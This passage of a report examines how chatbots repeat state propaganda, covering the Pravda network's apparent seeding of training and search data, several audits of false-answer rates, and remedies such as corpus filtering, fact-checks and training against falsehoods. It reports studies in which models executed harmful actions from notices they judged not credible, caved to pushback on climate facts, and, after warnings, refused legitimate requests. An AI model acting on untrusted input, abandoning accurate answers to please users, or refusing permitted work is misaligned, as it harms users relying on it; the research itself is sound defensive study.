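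Only four of these 34 answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation.

The researchers think it unlikely that the chatbots made up the false answers, because several chatbots supported the same false claims in response to the same prompts, and none invented web addresses. They did not test other explanations directly.

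They also argue that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda would have appeared for all kinds of prompts, not just narrow ones. This argument is weaker, because a link shows what a chatbot found in a search, and a model that had learned propaganda in training could repeat it without a link. Their results are good evidence that the network had not taken over search results on well-covered subjects by April 2025, but they don't show what the models had learned in training.

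### How a campaign can create or fill a void

"Grooming" and "data void" are compatible explanations, since grooming is something people do and a data void can exist whether or not anyone exploits it. Golebiewski and boyd subtitled their report "Where Missing Data Can Easily Be Exploited", so deliberate exploitation was part of the idea from the start.

The simplest way to create a void is to invent an event. Before the story about Truth Social appeared, no reliable outlet had any reason to report that Zelensky had not banned the app. For a while, the only pages that matched a question about the ban were those that repeated the lie. Thomas Germain did the same with a single page about a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented.

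One group can create the void and another can fill it. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that stages fake events, made the video of the burning effigy, and the Pravda network then spread the story in articles that the chatbots cited. Voids can also arise without a campaign, because a chatbot may be unable to read the reliable articles that exist. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) attributes this problem to newspapers' paywalls and crawler blocks.

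Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does. It copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and they would expect a network targeting voids to concentrate on obscure stories. But the network can fill voids without targeting them. Among the thousands of articles it publishes a day, some will concern events that nobody else has reported, and those are the ones a chatbot is likely to find.

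They also argue that ordinary users are unlikely to see such answers, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. This is probably true of most questions about Ukraine, but people who have just seen a fabricated story on social media are likely to ask about that story. In the leaked files that Baker and Bengani describe, the Social Design Agency claimed 86 million views for a false report that Zelensky had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai. The agency had reason to exaggerate, but even a small fraction of that audience would be many people with the same narrow question.

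Researchers could measure how much the Pravda network contributes to false answers by asking a chatbot the same questions twice, once with normal search results and once with every Pravda site removed. If the false answers disappeared, the network would have been supplying claims that the chatbot found in no other source. If the chatbot gave the same answers but cited RT or a Telegram channel instead, the network would have added little. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues ran this experiment.

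## How often current systems repeat false claims

In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of bad answers ranged from about a quarter in one test to 90% in another. Chatbots differ, but much of that range comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

### The choices behind an audit

Auditors usually start with claims that fact-checkers have found to be false. They turn each claim into one or more questions, ask several chatbots, and compare the answers with the fact-check.

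How often a chatbot repeats false claims depends heavily on how old the claims are. A chatbot that searches for an old myth will find plenty of corrections, but a search for a rumour from this week may find little reliable information, a gap known as a data void. NewsGuard tests claims in the month when they are spreading, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a chatbot repeats a false claim. "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" is neutral, while "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that it did. A chatbot can repeat the false claim in a leading question like the second without having learned it in training or found it on a web page.

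Auditors also decide whether the chatbot may search the web. If it may, its answers depend partly on what is online that day. Finally, auditors need a rule, such as NewsGuard's rule about caveats, for answers that repeat a claim and then cast doubt on it.

In most audits, researchers ask each question only once, so they miss errors that appear later in a conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate and then abandoned them when the user pushed back.

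### The NPR and NewsGuard test of July 2026

The American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to test how chatbots handle state propaganda (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question for each story. In mid-July, NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web search, and NPR graded the answers.

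On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

NPR judged each answer on three criteria: whether it opened with an accurate yes or no (or challenged the premise of a leading question), whether any part of it correctly analysed the claim or its sources, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three was a debunk, and one that met none was a complete fail. NPR called any mixture "muddled" and counted it as a failure.

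The table shows how much depends on that last rule. Six chatbots answering 30 questions each give 180 answers, and three-quarters of those is 135. The split among the other 45 is invented.

| Opens correctly | Analyses claim or sources correctly | Concludes correctly | Grade | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Debunk | 135 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Muddled | 20 |
| No | Yes | No | Muddled | 10 |
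| No | No | No | Complete fail | 15 |

Under NPR's rule, 45 of these 180 answers (25%) fail. The rate would be 14% if only wrong conclusions counted as failures, and 8% if only complete fails counted.

One answer from Meta AI shows why the middle cases are hard to grade. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it; a fake video had used the magazine's name. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse the paragraphs of disinformation above them.

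Google objected to the method, saying through a spokesperson that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection about context is partly fair for muddled answers, though a reader who stops after the opening lines would miss that context. The questions probably were unusual, which limits how far the rate applies to normal use but does not show that the answers were acceptable.

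#### Chatbots, search results and AI summaries

NPR also put the questions to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, which is Russian. For this comparison, it counted an answer as a failure only if the answer did nothing to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the story uncritically.

Chatbots failed less often than search results, and the AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than the results did. The scoring rule favors search engines, because a page of results passes if it has a single accurate link, even if the user never clicks it. This strengthens the evidence that chatbots do better than search results and weakens the evidence that the summaries do worse. Including Yandex, however, may have made search results look worse than those most Americans see.

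The summaries also differed by company. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the story most of the time. Bing's summaries mostly failed to debunk the story, but they appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so that result is based on at most 14 summaries. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Repeating the test would therefore give Bing a better score even if its model had not improved.

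### Why NewsGuard's rate doubled in a year

A year earlier, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) had reported a much worse result. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

According to the *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's analysts grade every answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, so answers that are neither non-responses nor misinformation must be debunks. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

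| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots also debunked false claims more often. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%, so much of the doubling came from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined. Whether the change is for the worse depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that answering more questions and searching the web made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more falsehoods.

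NewsGuard blames the decline on web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable pages. This is plausible, but the audit did not compare the same chatbots with search on and off. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Perplexity had one of the steepest declines, from debunking every false claim in August 2024 to repeating almost half of them a year later. Perplexity was already a search service in 2024, so adopting search cannot explain its decline.

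The rate also varies too much from month to month for a comparison of two Augusts to be reliable. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a combined rate of false answers and non-responses of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The combined rate rose to 35% in August. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within two months. A standard NewsGuard audit uses only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeats on every prompt adds ten percentage points. In January 2026 the rate of false answers was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

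#### NewsGuard's commercial interest

NewsGuard earns money from the problem it measures, and a high failure rate makes its products look more necessary. It offers AI companies its catalogue of false claims and its ratings of news sites, which they can use to train their models and block false answers. It has also launched NewsGuard AI, a subscription chatbot that draws only on sites the company considers reliable. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, said the product does the opposite of existing chatbots "in every respect".

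This is a reason to check NewsGuard's figures, but does not show they are wrong. The company publishes its grading rules, though not all of its prompts. In the July 2026 test, NPR graded the answers itself but relied on NewsGuard's choice of stories and its fact-checks, so that test is only partly independent. Wack's separate audits support the figures better. NPR reports that he tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

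### The same claims in English and Mandarin

NewsGuard ran another audit in July 2026 to see whether the language of a question matters. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China, five about Taiwan and five about the West. With neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. (Malign prompts do not count towards these figures.)

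Waight and colleagues, who measured slant, had found more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. This audit measured false claims instead. For example, when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the French company Mistral's chatbot answered that there was no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin it answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

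Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. Chatbots cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times when answering in Mandarin, but never cited any Sputnik site when answering in English. These citations are good evidence that retrieval contributed to the gap, though training on Chinese text could have too.

| Subject of the claims | English | Mandarin |
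|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

In both languages, the models did worse on claims about Taiwan than on claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. That would explain the difference between subjects but not the difference between languages, which was larger for claims about the West.

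The scores of individual chatbots are much less certain, because each one gave only 20 answers per language to these prompts. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, which Lin and Blachez describe as 2.5 times as likely, but that is a rise from two answers to five. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. The audit also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both long out of date by July 2026, alongside the much newer ChatGPT-5.5.

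### Fresh rumours and settled questions

Two projects by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact show how much the choice of questions matters. For the first, Full Fact (2026) used claims from its daily work. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, on subjects such as wars and AI-generated images, though this count does not give a failure rate. Some answers were correct a few days later, but others were still wrong after the fact-check was published.

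In the second project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions that Full Fact singled out. When the chatbots made mistakes, they usually gave out-of-date figures or applied rules for one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

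Reliable pages about voter identification have been online for years, but there may be none about a fake image that appeared yesterday. Although the two projects also differed in other ways, their results fit the data void explanation and suggest that a chatbot can do well on long-running controversies but poorly on a rumour the day it appears.

### Errors per answer and errors per claim

Some audits test chatbots on general news and check for any kind of mistake. In May 2026, the company Forum AI published results from giving 3,136 prompts to each of four chatbots. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, an answer about the 2026 US midterm elections had a 90% chance of being materially flawed.

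That figure combines factual errors, partisan slant and poor sources. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all the election answers failed only because of slant or sources. Across all subjects, about 30% of answers contained an error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

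Many of these errors were unrelated to misinformation on the web. Some answers gave a share price that was off by a few dollars, and one attributed quotations to a politician who had died months earlier. Forum AI graded the answers with language models, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If the models also disagree with the experts about accuracy 14% of the time, ChatGPT's 9% in particular is quite uncertain.

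The length of an answer also affects such a score. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, an answer with one claim is wrong 3% of the time, but an answer with 12 claims has a 31% chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of containing at least one error. This may be one reason why Claude had one of the highest error rates here, although it had the lowest, 10%, in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Rejecting a hoax is a different task from getting every detail of a long answer right, and the two audits also tested different versions.

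*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, avoided the problem of length by counting claims instead of answers. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages the overview cited. Human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

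The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, an overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but the cited page said it would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

The rate is much higher for whole overviews. About 58% of those the team could check contained at least one unsupported claim. An analysis for The New York Times had found a similar rate, 56%, among correct overviews, so the two results are compatible even though "one in nine" sounds much lower.

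The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the team did not read cited pages on Reddit, YouTube and other social platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the figures on the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers' software fetched it.

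Checking whether the cited pages support a claim also doesn't establish whether it is true. A claim can be true even if none of those pages mention it. The false 2024 advice to eat a small rock every day would have passed this test, because the overview linked to a page that recommended it.

Even two studies that both measure whether cited pages support an overview's claims can be hard to compare. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), on medical AI Overviews, scored only 12,175 of 24,060 statements. Many of the others had no citation and were reported separately. Xu and colleagues instead checked every claim against all the pages that the overview cited. The medical study's software was also stricter than its human coders, who thought the page supported the statement in 16 of the 19 cases where the two disagreed.

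### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Audit | What the auditors asked about | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed stories | Anything short of a full debunk | about 25% of answers |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, with malign prompts included | Repeating the claim | 35% of answers |
| Lin and Blachez, English | 10 claims favouring China | Repeating the claim | 24% of answers |
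| Forum AI, elections | US midterm elections | Error, slant or poor source | 90% of answers |
| Forum AI, all subjects | News and current affairs | At least one factual error | about 30% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | No support in the cited pages | 11% of claims |

These rates measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. Even a single set of answers can produce very different figures, depending on which problems are counted. In a study by 22 public broadcasters, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% contained major factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part.

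None of these rates measures how often models repeat false claims in ordinary use, because none of the auditors drew a representative sample of what people ask. NewsGuard picks claims that are likely to mislead. Even the trending searches that Xu and colleagues used were unusual, since about half concerned sport.

Hypothetically, suppose one in 200 questions to a chatbot is about a fresh piece of propaganda. The chatbot repeats the falsehood in 25% of those cases and repeats a falsehood in 2% of all other answers. Its overall rate is 0.005 × 25% + 0.995 × 2%, or about 2.1%. An audit of the propaganda alone would report 25%, which is the relevant figure for someone who has just seen a fake video and asks a chatbot about it.

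The audits are more useful for comparisons in which only one thing changes. Testing the same claims in two languages, or putting the same questions to chatbots and search engines, can show a difference even if the absolute rates depend on the auditors' choices.

### Absorbed or retrieved

When a chatbot with web search repeats a false claim, the claim may have come from its weights, from a page it retrieved or from the question itself. Audits that record only the answer cannot show which. Citations help a little. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those pages may have misled the model, or the stories with the fewest reliable reports may have been both harder to debunk and more likely to bring up state media.

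Dates probably rule out training as the source of the newest stories in NPR's test, which first appeared only weeks before it.

The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government sponsors, released a benchmark in 2026 that comes closer to testing the models' weights alone. It ran without web search, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models*. The institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The questions were based on 14 Russian propaganda narratives and worded in neutral, biased or manipulative ways. The institute scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that it repeated Russian talking points.

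Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, while Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. However, the grader was also a Claude model, Opus 4.5, and a model may score answers that resemble its own higher. Disinformation experts at the Estonian organisation Propastop validated the grading, which reduces this concern but may not remove it.

The benchmark also measures more than false claims. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), it ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its "strategic narratives". A model can therefore score low for giving a slanted opinion, which a leading question can prompt even if the model learned nothing from Russian websites.

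Auditors could distinguish falsehoods a model learned in training from those it retrieved by asking the same model the same neutral questions with search on and off, a comparison outsiders could not make for the glue answer. A falsehood that appears only with search on most likely came from a retrieved page. One that appears only with search off suggests that the model had learned it or made it up, and that retrieved pages corrected it. If it appears both times, the model can produce it without search, though a retrieved page may have reinforced it.

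## Filtering, fact-checks and other remedies

A developer can keep false pages out of the training corpus, train the model to reject falsehoods that get through, or control which pages the model uses when it answers. Fact-checkers can publish corrections for crawlers to collect.

### Removing pages from the corpus

The Latvian company Tilde has published an unusually open account of how it filtered out propaganda for TildeOpen, its 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and blocked unsafe or low-quality sources. They also blocked domains under European Union sanctions, and they count the Pravda network among these. The EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and the developers treated blocking sanctioned domains as a legal obligation.

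The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda. The developers used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the documents. They argue that Russian law makes text on these subjects one-sided, since people who publicly oppose the war can be imprisoned for up to 15 years.

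Filtering by subject removes true text along with false. A Russian exile's essay against the war could easily share a cluster with a propaganda article. The developers acknowledge they may have lost cultural nuance, for example from forums. The filter also covered only Russian, so only the general filters could catch propaganda translated into Finnish or Czech.

Nobody knows how much the filtering changed the model's answers. Training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and the developers did not have the resources for further runs to test individual choices. They did not formally test the model for bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda.

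### What a blocklist misses

Blocking sites works only if propaganda stays on the blocked sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,183 pages that four search engines returned in January 2024. The searches were in nine languages and concerned 20 narratives promoted by Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions on Russia mainly hurt Europe. Trained coders reviewed each page and judged that 388 supported the narrative.

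The researchers then merged four public lists of propaganda sites and flagged every page from a listed domain. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, so most are approximate.

| | Supports the narrative | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| On the blocklist | 137 | 180 |
| Not on the blocklist | 251 | 1,610 |

The blocklist caught 35% of the supporting pages, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on sites run by mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had backfired on Europe.

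The 35% doesn't measure how much false text a blocklist would catch. It comes from search results rather than a training corpus, and about half of those results came from queries worded like propaganda. A page can also support a narrative without stating anything false. The *taz* commentary, for example, is a political opinion, and a developer may have no good reason to remove it.

A language model that reads each page does better. GPT-5.4 found 69% of the pages that supported the narrative, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support it. Smaller models often misclassified pages that only discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

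Even GPT-5.4 could cause many wrong deletions in a corpus where pages that support a narrative are rarer. It flagged about 5.5% of the pages that did not support one. If only 100 of 10,000 pages on these subjects supported a narrative, the model would, at the same error rates, find 69 of them and wrongly flag about 550 others, so nearly nine in ten deletions would be mistakes.

### Who decides, and what the model loses

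The SWARM coders disagreed on about 25% of the pages about whether the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only about 4% of those about whether homosexual soldiers make Ukraine's army weak. A filter for concrete claims would therefore be easier to defend than one for interpretations.

Tilde left part of the decision to the EU and to Latvia's media regulator. This gives the filter a public legal basis, and a European court has upheld the ban on state outlets. But a government that censors its press could use the same procedure to remove its critics from a model's training text.

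Ferentinos and colleagues advise caution with political subjects because a model should reflect authentic political debate. They suggest milder measures, such as keeping an account of a financial scam but removing extensive repetition of it, or giving authoritative sources more weight on sensitive subjects. Reducing repetition makes sense because frequency strongly affects what a model learns.

Deleting every mention of a falsehood from the training data has another drawback. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* that a model trained on a cleaned corpus has not learned to reject the falsehoods it never saw. Those falsehoods can still appear in users' prompts and retrieved pages. Deletion would also remove the corrections, as with "vegetative electron microscopy".

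A model can reject some myths using general knowledge, such as the fact that glue is not food, without being trained on a page about glue on pizza. Raza and colleagues' argument is plausible but untested, because they did not train a model on a filtered corpus for comparison. Labelling each document with its source would keep the myths available, but experiments using web addresses as labels have not shown that this makes a model discount unreliable sites.

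### Publishing corrections

Fact-checkers add true text to the web instead of removing false text. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes an audit of four leading models using 63 fabricated stories from eight known influence operations. Of the 2,268 responses, 81% rejected the story, 3% repeated it, and 16% left it unclear whether the story was true.

The models rejected 93% of stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. Since the overall rate was 81%, fact-checkers must have covered only about three in ten of the stories, or roughly 19. The models seldom repeated any story outright, so most of the difference must come from their giving clear rejections instead of vague answers more often when a story had been debunked.

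The researchers think the models learned from the fact-checks during training. When a correction was published before a model's training cutoff, the model's answers used the correction's specific vocabulary. This suggests that the correction, or an article quoting it, was in the training data. The shared vocabulary doesn't show what the model would have answered without the correction, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

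Fact-checkers choose which stories to debunk, so the comparison is not a randomised test. They probably choose prominent stories, which newspapers also cover and officials deny. According to Lawfare, the problem similarly lies in less visible subjects, where credible coverage and fact-checks are scarce. A debunked story therefore probably has more accurate text of every kind written about it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that fact-checks have no effect, and that models reject 95% of prominent stories and 75% of obscure ones. If 90% of the debunked stories are prominent but only 5% of the others are, the models will reject 93% of the debunked stories and 76% of the others, the same rates as in the audit.

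Researchers could find out whether fact-checks make models less likely to repeat fabrications by randomly choosing which new ones to debunk, then testing models trained afterwards. This would mean deliberately leaving some fabrications uncorrected, though fact-checkers already lack the time to cover them all. Researchers could also test the same story on similar models, some with training text that ended shortly before the fact-check appeared and others with text that ended shortly after.

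Corrections also have to reach the models. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers may keep its fact-checks and other articles out of training data. A correction can also spread the false claim, as when Google took the glue recipe from articles making fun of it. Still, publishing a fact-check needs no cooperation from AI companies and helps human readers too. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest that developers who rely on fact-checkers should help pay for their work.

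### Training a model to reject falsehoods

Developers can also use fact-checks as training examples. Raza and colleagues call this "immunisation", by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened germ. They collected 1,611 false claims (1,847 according to an appendix) about politics, health and science, labelled each as false and paired it with a correction. They mixed these pairs with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, then trained four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture.

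When labelled falsehoods made up 5% of the training text, the models' average score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that were not in the training set, up from 45.8%. The table shows how different proportions of labelled falsehoods affected one of the models, Mistral-7B, with its score on MMLU, a broad exam, in the last column.

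| Labelled falsehoods in training | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The first row shows the model before any of this training, so part of the gain in the second row could come from the ordinary questions. The further gains up to 10% are better evidence that the labelled falsehoods helped. At 20%, there was little more to gain, and the exam score was 3.2 points below the original model's.

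Protection carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. This matters because some new rumours will always be about subjects the training examples did not cover.

The experiment's main weakness is that it counted rejections only of false claims, so a model that called every claim false would score 100%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunised models might refuse legitimate questions, for example about vaccines, but they did not measure how often this happens. The TruthfulQA scores do not rule it out, because the right answer on that test is often a denial.

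HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, of the University of Cambridge, recommend "inoculation prompting". Developers explicitly ask a model to misbehave in controlled settings during training, to prevent such behaviour later.

### Distrusting a message and obeying it anyway

A model that learns to call a claim false may still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 196 false notices about passwords, payments or practical arrangements such as schedules. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice said, using simulated tools for actions such as making a payment or changing a calendar.

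Even when a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The models' actions often did not match their ratings, much as the models that judged Britannica more trustworthy than 4chan still used 4chan's claims.

The researchers tried a simple warning about misinformation. They also gave each model a genuine version of every notice to see whether the warning stopped it from doing legitimate work.

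| Model | Harmful actions, no rating first | Harmful actions, rating first | Harmful actions, rating and warning | Legitimate actions, rating first | Legitimate actions, rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
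| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Just asking for a rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so a test that starts with this question makes models look safer than they are in ordinary use. The warning helped four of the five models, but Gemini then completed only about half of the legitimate requests. Adding examples of misinformation and explaining what was wrong with them worked no better than the warning alone.

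Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models on 249 false notices, which the models should refuse, and 249 genuine ones, which they should act on. They trained a comparison group only on genuine notices. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

| Model and test | Original model | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on false and genuine notices |
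|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on false notices protected the models much better when they rated each message first, but users would rarely ask for a rating. Without it, Llama's results varied so much between training runs that the benefit is uncertain. Gemma was better protected, but when it rated messages first, it completed only 83.9% of genuine requests, down from 97.5% before training.

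Training only on genuine notices made both models more likely to follow false ones. Immunisation therefore looks more effective when compared with this training than with the original models. For Llama with the rating, the reduction is about 70 percentage points compared with training only on genuine notices, and about 50 compared with the original model.

The users in this experiment explicitly asked for the harmful action, and the models could not check some of the notices. When users instead asked the assistant to handle a notice appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, but legitimate actions fell by about as much. All the false notices were in the prompt, so the experiment concerns misinformation in a model's input, not falsehoods learned in pretraining.

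### Supplying fact-checks with the question

Retrieval can give a model a fact-check without retraining. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models had to match PolitiFact's rating. They were tested with and without reasoning, web search, and summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles.

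The study scored the models by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 scores for the six ratings. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave a rating with how many of the claims deserving that rating it identified. Ordinary models without any help scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Calling a "Mostly true" claim "Half true" also counts as an error, so these low scores do not mean that the models rated most false claims as true.

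| Help given to the model | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | +0.06 on average |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| PolitiFact summaries, ordinary models | +0.26 to +0.66 |

The summaries raised scores by an average of 233%. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best set-up scored 0.90 with the summaries, up from 0.27 without them. Reasoning may have helped so little because it adds no new evidence.

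However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database placed the right article among its first three results 96% of the time. A model could often succeed by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. The experiment is good evidence that models use a reliable answer when they receive one, but weak evidence that they can weigh the facts themselves.

The results for web search are also more mixed than the average suggests. Search gave GPT-4o most of the improvement that the summaries could have given it, and 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article. Gemini models did worse with search than without it, but they almost never cited a page, so they may have made little use of the search results.

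DeVerna and colleagues warn that their test provides little evidence about breaking news, because most of the claims were older than the test. A curated database cannot contain a fact-check that nobody has written yet. It also needs constant updating and a way to handle conflicting evidence. Its editors decide whose verdicts to include, much as the makers of a blocklist decide which sites to exclude. Political balance is a concern for open search too. The sources GPT models cited were nearly all credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but leaned left overall.

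NewsGuard sells a system that limits which sites a model may use and supplies corrections. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test with 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. Ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while the model with NewsGuard's data never did.

NewsGuard was testing its own product on the kind of claims its database already tracks, so the result does not show how the system would handle a false claim that NewsGuard had not yet found. A fairer comparison would have used the same model with and without the filters, and tested each filter separately.

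SWARM applies more directly to the site filter than to the training corpus, because its pages came from search engines. A search system that used the researchers' blocklist would still have let through 251 of the 388 pages that supported Russian narratives. A correction matched to the claim can help wherever the claim appears, but someone has to write the correction first.

### Blocking a page leaves the weights unchanged

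A site filter changes only the text in a model's input, so it can remove the effect of a retrieved page but not of training. In the example of Australia's capital, blocking the travel blog would return the probability of "Sydney" to 2%, its value without search. But if false pages in the training corpus had already raised that value to 30%, blocking those pages in search would not lower it.

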